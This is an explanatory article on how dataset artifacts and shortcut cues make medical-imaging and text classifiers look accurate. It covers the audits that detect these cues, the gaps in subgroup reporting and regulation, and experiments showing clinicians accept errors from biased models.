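A fact-checking experiment shows how much such a test can miss. A fact-checking model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The easiest way to make training examples of insufficient evidence is to replace the evidence with a fixed placeholder. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), Qiu, Han and Huang trained a model on such examples. When the test examples also contained the placeholder, the model's F1 score for recognising insufficient evidence was 1, the best possible.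 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.) Its score was 0 when the test examples instead contained evidence that was on topic but did not settle the claim.

The model got all 54 of the harder examples that human annotators had checked wrong, giving the correct label an average probability of 1.3%, because it had learned to recognise the placeholder. The researchers chose the placeholder as an extreme case, but a model trained on unrelated passages also did poorly, labelling only 22% of the 54 examples correctly. A model trained on passages that closely matched the claim without settling it labelled 69% correctly.

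### What averages and rankings hide

Average accuracy can hide a failure even when the test set contains cases that would reveal it. Suppose a test set has 10,000 scans, of which 20 show a horseshoe kidney. A model that is right about 99% of the typical scans and 5% of the horseshoe kidneys would have an overall accuracy of 98.8%. Correcting all its errors on horseshoe kidneys would add only 0.2 percentage points. A model that always reports two separate kidneys would score higher, at 99.8%, despite missing every horseshoe kidney.

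Reporting the two groups separately solves this problem only if the test set has enough atypical cases. One correct answer out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 25%. With a base rate of 1 in 500, more than a third of random test sets of 500 scans would contain no horseshoe kidney. Someone also has to know which groups to separate. The gap between collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain became known only after a radiologist looked through a network's errors.

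AUC misses a wrong prior for a different reason, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases. If a model's prior for horseshoe kidney is 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 500, the odds it gives are about 100 times too low for every patient. The ranking stays the same, so AUC does too, even though the model now misses the condition on scans that show it plainly. A calibration check can catch this error, but not if the test set comes from the same unrepresentative collection, where the condition is that rare.

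A classifier can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 on three diagnostic tasks, but on all three their predicted probabilities poorly matched how often patients had the disease.

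### Can explanations reveal an unknown cue?

Many developers use explanation methods to look for shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most influenced an answer, as in the saliency maps that DeGrave's group used. Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

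The researchers planted cues so they would know what a good explanation should show. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks to estimate bone age from the X-rays. They trained other networks on images with added stripes or a blurred background. They also trained normal networks that did not rely on any of these cues.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one and the network relied on it. For the bone-age task, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw only the map could easily mistake a normal network for one that relied on the tag.

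Concept activation gave fewer false alarms, but it could detect the tag only if the user had thought to define "tag" as a concept. Otherwise, its results did not differ detectably between the normal networks and those that relied on the tag. Both attribution and concept activation had trouble detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about planted cues gave classifiers that relied on them a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three explanation methods. The explanations made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those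 using concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Comparing explanations from a suspect model with those from a clean one may well reveal a difference. But someone checking a single model seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

### Five kinds of audit

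Other audits test for artifacts and shortcuts more directly. They differ in what they can establish:

| Audit | Is the cue available? | Does the model use it? | Can it find a cue nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the input | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, but without identifying it |
| Screen the dataset | Yes | No | Only among recorded attributes |
| Change one thing | Not its purpose | Yes | No |
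| Test at another site | No | Suggestive | It can show that something is wrong |
| Inspect the model's internals | Yes | Not by itself | Sometimes |

### Removing part of the input

The simplest audit gives a model too little information to do the task properly. If the model still does well, the remaining input must contain clues to the answer. The mirage score is based on such a test, and researchers working on language used the same idea years earlier.

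In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers paid workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI examples and about 53% of MultiNLI examples correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

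The workers had left clues, which the researchers called annotation artifacts. Many contradicted the premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no". For true hypotheses, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses that the premise neither confirmed nor contradicted tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose. Hypotheses that mentioned cats tended to be contradictions, probably because so many of the premises described photographs of dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used "animals outdoors" as an example of a true description of two dogs in a field.

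Other datasets contain similar clues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of ten datasets.

This test shows that clues are available, but a model given the full input may not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models given the full input scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that it relied partly on the clues. But it must also have used the premises, since it did far better than chance on questions where the clues tended to mislead.

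A small gain from adding the missing input does not always point to an artifact either. In two of the three parts of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset designed to be hard for models, a strong model given both sentences did little better than one given only the hypothesis. Both did poorly, so the gap was probably small because the questions were too difficult.

Recent audits have found strong clues to the label in other widely used text datasets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from other publishers. A classifier given only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", reached an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles shared no subject labels.

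Verma then removed the subject labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, and was still 0.926 after deleting the 1,000 most informative words. The classifier was relying on the publishers' general style, which deleting specific words could not remove.

Truthfulness tests have similar problems. In TruthfulQA, a model chooses between a true answer and a common misconception. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer with six simple measurements, such as its length and number of negative words. Using only these measurements, and not the question, a classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the strongest clue, and it is partly legitimate because the natural reply to a misconception is often "no".

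Length was a clearer artifact in HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and invented answers. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six measurements separated the two with an AUC of 0.973. HaluBench, a later test set, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA.

A low score in such an audit does not rule out clues, because a stronger classifier might find more. Namjoo and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained on the TruthfulQA answer options alone reached 83%. But some of that score may reflect knowledge of which statements are true rather than clues in how they are written.

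In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 7,706 medical questions with images. Open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options, compared with roughly 20% for random guessing. A patient's history can sometimes identify the disease, so a correct answer without the image does not always point to an artifact. However, a question that can be answered without the image still does not test whether a model can read it.

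### Cleaning a test set with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues turned this audit into a method for comparing models, called B-Clean. Each model answers all the questions without the images. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three test sets. On the microscopy set MicroVQA, the models' accuracy fell from 62–69% to 15–23%.

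These figures exaggerate how much the text reveals about the answers, because B-Clean also deletes questions that models got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. Every model answered the remaining questions wrongly without the image, so a model that still leans towards the same answers with the image is leaning towards wrong ones. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15% on the cleaned MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from chance.

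After cleaning, the second- and third-place models swapped places on two of the three test sets. But they were only 1 point apart on the 428 questions left in one set and 2 points apart on the 514 left in the other, so chance could explain both swaps. The cleaned set also depends on which models took part, and Asadi and colleagues warn against using it to judge other models.

Deleting easy questions can create an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains the word "no". In the remaining data, "no" would indicate that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

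### Screening a dataset before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, which examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). The audit takes the data, the labels and any recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year an image was taken, and gives each attribute two scores.

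The first is utility, which measures how much an attribute *A* reveals about the label *Y*:

utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose half of the moles in a dataset are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 75% of the malignant ones and 25% of the others. The uncertainty about the diagnosis, H(Y), is 1 bit. Knowing whether a ruler is present reduces it to H(Y | A) = 0.81 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.19 bits.

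The second score is detectability, which measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the data. The auditors divide the dataset into parts and train networks to predict the attribute, so that each case gets a prediction *Â* from a network that did not train on it. They then calculate

detectability = I(A; Â)

An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

Detectability can mislead when an attribute goes together with the disease, because a network might predict the attribute by recognising the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with an artifact that did not exist. They marked some skin images as having it, more often when the mole was malignant, but left the images unchanged. Networks still predicted the marks better than chance. The researchers therefore measured the information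 that remains once the diagnosis is known:

I(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

This value was indistinguishable from zero for the imaginary artifact and close to its maximum of 1 for real noise added to the images, except at the faintest levels, where networks also detected the noise less reliably.

G-AUDIT makes a similar correction by training a separate network for each diagnosis. It does this only when the label affects the data, as a disease affects an image. When the data affect the label, as a patient's condition affects whether they die, the correction can create a false link. Among patients who died, for example, those without serious injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in patients as a whole.

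Drenkow and colleagues first audited a collection of 25,331 skin images. The scores below are adjusted for chance and for the number of categories.

| Attribute | Utility for predicting malignancy | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
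| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size probably indicate the camera or clinic. Networks could recover the year and original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

To estimate how much a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could hurt performance, the researchers planted a visible marker with about the same utility, trained models on those images, and tested them on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and rarely point to the wrong diagnosis every time.

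The second dataset contained 5,201 extracts from medical records, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of three versions of the task, the clinical department had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so an audit of race and sex alone would have missed the strongest association. Departments also see different groups of patients, so a model that relied on the department could still treat those groups differently.

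The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who died. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Some were drugs that support blood pressure, which may be valid evidence of severe illness. The two scores cannot separate valid evidence from an artifact, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are artifacts.

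The audit's main limit is that it can examine only recorded attributes. It can find chest drains only if the dataset has labels showing which images contain one, although Drenkow and colleagues write that it would find such shortcuts automatically. Other researchers had to add those labels to the NIH collection later. G-AUDIT would have missed the circular skin markers in the mammography dataset, which had no record of them. Because it examines attributes one at a time, it could also overlook two that are informative only in combination.

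### Changing one thing

To find out whether a model uses a cue, an auditor can add, remove or replace it and see whether the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance in this way before testing any explanations. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with it, then added the cue:

reliance score = share of these images that the model now assigns to that class

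A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue.

Editing an image can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the test needs a control. Suppose an auditor adds a chest drain to 1,000 X-rays of healthy lungs, and the model then labels 300 of them as collapsed. If a meaningless patch of the same size leads to 40 such labels, about 260 of the 300 are due to the drain. DeGrave's group included a control of this kind when they swapped side markers.

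Wang and colleagues noticed that the correct option in many multiple-choice medical questions was longer and more specific than the wrong ones. They edited wrong options in 306 questions to reduce this difference, and ran each version 20 times per model to average out random variation. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This suggests that the edits made those particular options more attractive to the models, rather than making the questions harder in general.

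The extra detail may also have made those options more plausible, which would have lowered accuracy even for a model that ignored length. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to answer options to be medically valid, but a valid edit can still change an option's plausibility as well as its length.

Paired tests give the strongest evidence that a model uses a cue, because the inputs in each pair are nearly the same except for the cue. But the auditor has to think of the cue first.

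### Testing at another site

Testers don't need to know which cue a model has learned to test it at another hospital or on data from another publisher. If the model relies on something specific to its original source, its performance should drop, though the drop is hard to explain.

Verma trained a classifier on some news topics and tested it on others. F1 dropped from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the new topics had a different proportion of fake articles. When Verma restored the original proportion, F1 was 0.943. A measure that does not depend on a decision threshold still fell by 5.2 points, which confirms a real failure to generalise, though a smaller one than the original drop in F1 suggested.

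DistilBERT, a more powerful language model, did better on the original topics, with an F1 of 0.999, but fell to 0.689 on the new topics even after the same correction. Anyone choosing between the two models by an ordinary test would have picked DistilBERT, although it did worse on the new topics.

Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked statements. The models did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. LIAR contains short claims instead of full articles, so the change of format may explain part of the failure. Even so, the result suggests that the models had not learned to recognise falsehood.

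Good results on new data are reassuring only about cues that differ between the new data and the old. When Verma tested on articles from a different period but the same publishers, performance hardly changed, because the publishers' style was still there. A shortcut based on chest drains could survive a move to another hospital for the same reason.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors can also examine a model's internal features, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a cue from them.

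Achara and colleagues showed why a successful probe does not prove that a network uses a cue. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one training set, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 99.5% of images, while in another, sex and diagnosis were unrelated. A probe recovered sex from the first network's features with an AUC of 0.924 and from the second's with an AUC of 0.909. The scores were nearly equal, although the first network did much worse on patients whose sex pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

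Their own audit, OSCAR, compares where networks look. It needs three of them: the suspect network, a baseline trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the attribute, here sex. The auditor makes an attribution map for every test image, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by importance for each network. Any two networks may agree simply because both look at the chest, so OSCAR removes the part of each ranking that the baseline can predict:

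OSCAR score = corr(e_suspect, e_sex)

Here e_suspect and e_sex are the residuals from fitting each network's ranking to the baseline's. A high score means that where the suspect network differs from the baseline, it tends to focus on the same areas as the sex network.

When sex and diagnosis were strongly correlated in the training images, the OSCAR score was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the images. The score fell towards zero as they added training images that broke the correlation. Unlike the probe, OSCAR therefore distinguished the biased networks from the more balanced ones.

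OSCAR's evidence remains indirect, because two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons. The method also needs images that line up with each other, a record of each patient's sex and enough data to train a balanced baseline. It can locate a cue that people cannot see, but someone first has to name the attribute associated with that cue.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts without training a baseline. They placed 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network, trained them to make the diagnosis, and recorded how their confidence changed from layer to layer. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had linked rises in the later layers to local objects and rises in the earlier layers to noise spread across the image. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose in the later layers, which would fit either a shortcut based on drains or a network that recognises the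 disease itself there.

Their comparison between two makes of scanner was weaker still, since one make had only four test images with a collapsed lung. The researchers also inspected five images labeled as having no drain and found a drain in three of them. They also found an X-ray of a skull with a lung diagnosis. An audit that depends on labels can fail when the labels are wrong, and here looking at a few images revealed problems that the curves had not.

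The audit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to finding a cue without a name or a label. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to.

Researchers at the company Goodfire applied it to an X-ray model and obtained 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated training images with a collapsed lung from those without one. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue rather than a sign of the disease. Claude had no labels showing which images contained drains.

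It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. Several responded to chest drains, and others to heart monitor wires, printed text, and image borders. The researchers had asked about spurious cues in general, so they didn't have to list these cues in advance.

This was an easy case, however. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so features for drains were bound to be among the 120. Drains are also the best-known shortcut for this diagnosis, and the language model had probably learned about them from published research. The features show what the X-ray model represents, but an auditor would still have to change them to learn which ones affect a diagnosis. The method also requires features that a language model can describe, and it might not be able to describe a faint sensor trace like those in the photoacoustic images.

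## What users are told and what happens when they rely on a wrong prior

For a model's error to harm someone, a person must accept the wrong answer, and the result must be worse than it would have been without the model. A radiologist who spots a horseshoe kidney that a model missed, for example, stops the error before it reaches the patient. An art director who prints a generated clock showing 10:10 instead of 2:35 has accepted the error, but nobody is worse off.

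Suppose 1,000 people have a collapsed lung and no chest drain, and a model misses 400 of them. Doctors would have caught 200 of these on their own, but they trust the model and miss them too, and the delay does lasting damage to 50 of those patients. Most research on dataset artifacts measures the model's errors, which are the 400 missed cases in this example. Experiments with clinicians measure how often people accept such errors, and very little research measures the damage to patients.

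### What buyers and users can find out

Users are more likely to catch an error if they know where to expect it, but the published evidence on commercial products rarely includes that information. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients. Most (392) described the patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance for any of those groups. Only eight reported both the patients' race and the product's performance by race. Newer studies were not detectably more likely to report results by group.

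An overall result leaves a lot of room for differences between groups. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whose illness a product detects. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest value that a group could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

In their data, one chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed patients were women, the sensitivity would be 66% for women and 100% for men. If a group made up 14% of patients, the product could miss every case in that group and still have an average sensitivity of 84%. These calculations assume that each group's share of ill patients equals its share of all patients, which may not be true. These are worst cases, and the researchers do not suggest that the product performs that badly for women. They note that there is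 little evidence either way on bias in commercial products.

The formula also applies to groups that demographic tables leave out, such as collapsed-lung cases without a chest drain. If these make up 20% of all collapsed-lung cases, overall sensitivity can be 84% even if the model detects only 20% of them.

Results by group are also unreliable if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study of tuberculosis detection would need at least 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% reasonably well. If 10% of patients tested have tuberculosis, the study would need to test about 2,800 people. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 were probably too small.

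Product documents have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the sampled products approved in Japan. Documents for three products (15%) included results for different makes of scanner. One of these products, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one make and 69% on another. In the United States, HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found* describes a study of 24 authorised AI devices for dementia, half of which had no available information about their training or validation data.

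Public datasets often lack the information that a developer would need to report such results. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, describes a study of more than 200 public medical imaging datasets. A third of the images had no recorded age, and fewer than 2% of the rest showed children. In the same study, classifiers trained on adults to detect an enlarged heart gave the most false alarms in children under two, according to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*. Adjusting for differences in image contrast did not remove the pattern. One likely reason is that a healthy infant's heart takes up a larger share of the chest than an adult's.

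Researchers also discover problems after a dataset is published, and its users may never hear of them. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "living review", a database that links each medical imaging dataset to later findings about it, such as shortcuts, labelling errors and new annotations. The first version linked 16 datasets to 24 findings. One of the datasets is CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Researchers later wrote a datasheet describing how the data was created and what its limits are, but CheXpert itself does not link to the datasheet.

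### Which disclosure duties apply now

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also take measures against those biases and identify gaps in the data. The duty is not limited to demographic bias, so it could cover artifacts such as a chest drain or a hospital's metal token.

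The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires developers to give the organisations that use their systems instructions describing each system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. The instructions must also include performance for specific groups and information about the training data, but only "when appropriate". Developers cannot disclose a shortcut they have not found, so the value of these instructions will depend on how thoroughly they examine their data.

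Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly. A medical model with a shortcut could therefore stay in use after 2028 without its developer ever having to examine its training data under Article 10. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

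The rules for medical devices may also change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make medical device law their main framework.

The July changes also gave more developers and users of AI a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. This makes audits by group easier, but as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, the change does not require anyone to do them.

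In the United States, the main document on the subject is draft guidance from the FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices. The draft, reproduced by Innolitics, recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. When the FDA published the draft in January 2025, it described it as "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". The agency's plan for the 2026 fiscal year put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for 2027. Even final guidance would consist of recommendations, which manufacturers could depart from if they met the law's requirements in another way.

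The FDA has relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will no longer enforce its device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. This applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption, which exclude software that analyses medical images. A single recommendation can save time, but it leaves out alternatives that might have prompted a clinician to question it.

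Regulatory approval does not fill these gaps. Walston and colleagues point out that approval in Europe or the United States indicates that a product works for its intended use, but not that it works equally well for every group.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether users notice a model's bias without being warned about it. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

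Two cases came without AI to establish a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six came with a model's predictions. Three of these used a standard model, and the other three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of at least 30, and COPD when the X-ray was blurred.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed by the following number of percentage points:

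| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions therefore reduced accuracy much more than the standard ones improved it. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) states that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but even the top of that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

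The explanations contained evidence of the bias. For patients over 80, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But highlighting shows only which parts of an image a model used. To recognise the bias, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was inferring the patient's age from the bones and using it in place of evidence from the lungs.

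Given these averages, a hospital could overlook the harm. Suppose the model is biased for 10% of the hospital's patients and behaves like the standard model for the rest. Without explanations, accuracy would fall by 11.3 points in the first group and rise by 2.9 in the second, for an overall gain of about 1.5 points. The hospital would see an improvement even though one patient in ten was getting worse diagnoses. Overall accuracy would fall only if the model were biased for more than about 20% of patients.

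The experiment is strong evidence that clinicians accept errors caused by a wrong prior, because the researchers controlled the bias and assigned the explanations at random. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in hospitals, because the bias was artificial and strong, the clinicians did not know the patients, and their answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

### Experience, training and warnings

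Experience only partly protects users from wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study of mammography, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

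General training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to assess its output critically. All the doctors received diagnostic suggestions from a language model for six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% overall, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was probably larger on the three cases with errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

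Both experiments used errors that the researchers chose rather than errors from a model's learned prior. They show how readily clinicians accept wrong advice, but errors from a learned prior may be harder or easier to spot, depending on how closely they match the clinician's own expectations.

A warning about a specific bias could work better than general caution, because the user learns when to distrust the model. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80. The prediction is equally likely whether or not such a patient has pneumonia (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a doctor who knows about the bias should ignore the prediction for those patients but can still use the model for others. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which predictions to ignore, and could lead the doctor to dismiss a good prediction about a younger patient.

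None of these three experiments tested such a specific warning. The closest evidence comes from Adebayo's dog-breed experiment, where warned participants rejected a classifier only if they also saw how much it depended on each named concept. This suggests that people need information about the particular model as well as a reason to be suspicious, but the participants were not clinicians.

### Asthma patients who looked safe

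In a 2015 paper on intelligible models for healthcare, Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case in which researchers discovered a dangerous pattern before anyone used the model on patients. In the 1990s, a project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

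Another model trained on the same data produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem because the rule correctly described the records. Suppose 10% of typical pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, and 15% would die if they stayed at home. The records contain only the 5% rate, so a model that predicts 5% is accurate and well calibrated on new records from the same hospitals. If a hospital used this prediction to send asthma patients home, they would lose the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%, and three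 times as many would die.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not see what other similar patterns the network contained, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. Caruana's group later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, with one graph for each risk factor, and found the asthma pattern again.

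In this case the harm was averted, through both method and luck. The pattern was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors knew about asthma, and because asthma was one of the recorded variables. If a chest X-ray model relies on the look of a bedside image, it has no readable rule that would reveal this.

### Why errors from a prior are worse than random ones

Two models with the same error rate can pose very different risks. Suppose each misses 10% of ill patients on a single scan. The first errs at random on each scan, so three scans would leave about one in 1,000 ill patients undetected. The second has a wrong prior about one patient in ten and always misses the illness in those patients, so 100 in 1,000 would remain undetected however many scans they had.

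Checking the answer with a second model may not help, because models trained on similar data can share a prior. Mayer's 25 models, for example, almost always made the same mistake about fused kidneys. A doctor who compared two of them would usually have found that they agreed, and might have become more confident in the wrong answer.

The errors are also hard to notice because they are the answers people expect. A doctor would double-check a report of seven kidneys but not a report of two, even if the patient had only one. Doctors' expectations come partly from the same textbooks and common cases as the model's, so human review is likely to be weakest where a prior is most misleading.

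Accepted errors can then become training data. Suppose that 1 patient in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, that a model misses 80% of these cases, and that doctors accept half of the misses. The hospital's records will show the condition in only 60% of the people who have it, or about 1 patient in 833. A new model trained on those records learns a lower prior, so it may miss more cases, and the next set of records may understate the condition even more. As long as doctors catch half of the misses, the recorded rate cannot fall below half of the true rate, but it could fall further if they come to rely on the model more and catch fewer.

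Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

### Documented injuries

Well-documented injuries traced to a dataset artifact appear to be rare. The studies of chest drains, hospital tokens and atypical anatomy measured only the model's errors, and the *JAMA* experiment measured only diagnoses of written cases.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for future illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. This bias is a dataset artifact because it came from the choice of label. The researchers calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those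 automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software therefore made ill Black patients less likely to be offered help, but the study did not measure how much their health suffered as a result.

The small number of recorded injuries is weak evidence that models are safe, because few people are in a position to record them. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that most devices reached the market without being tested for whether they helped or harmed patients. The trials that were run often excluded the patients for whom a prior is most likely to be wrong. Almost all excluded children, and a third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant patients.

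Hospitals would also struggle to notice the harm in their own figures. Suppose a hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs without a drain each year. Its doctors used to miss 10, and now that they rely on a model they miss 16. The number of missed cases could easily vary that much from one year to the next by chance.

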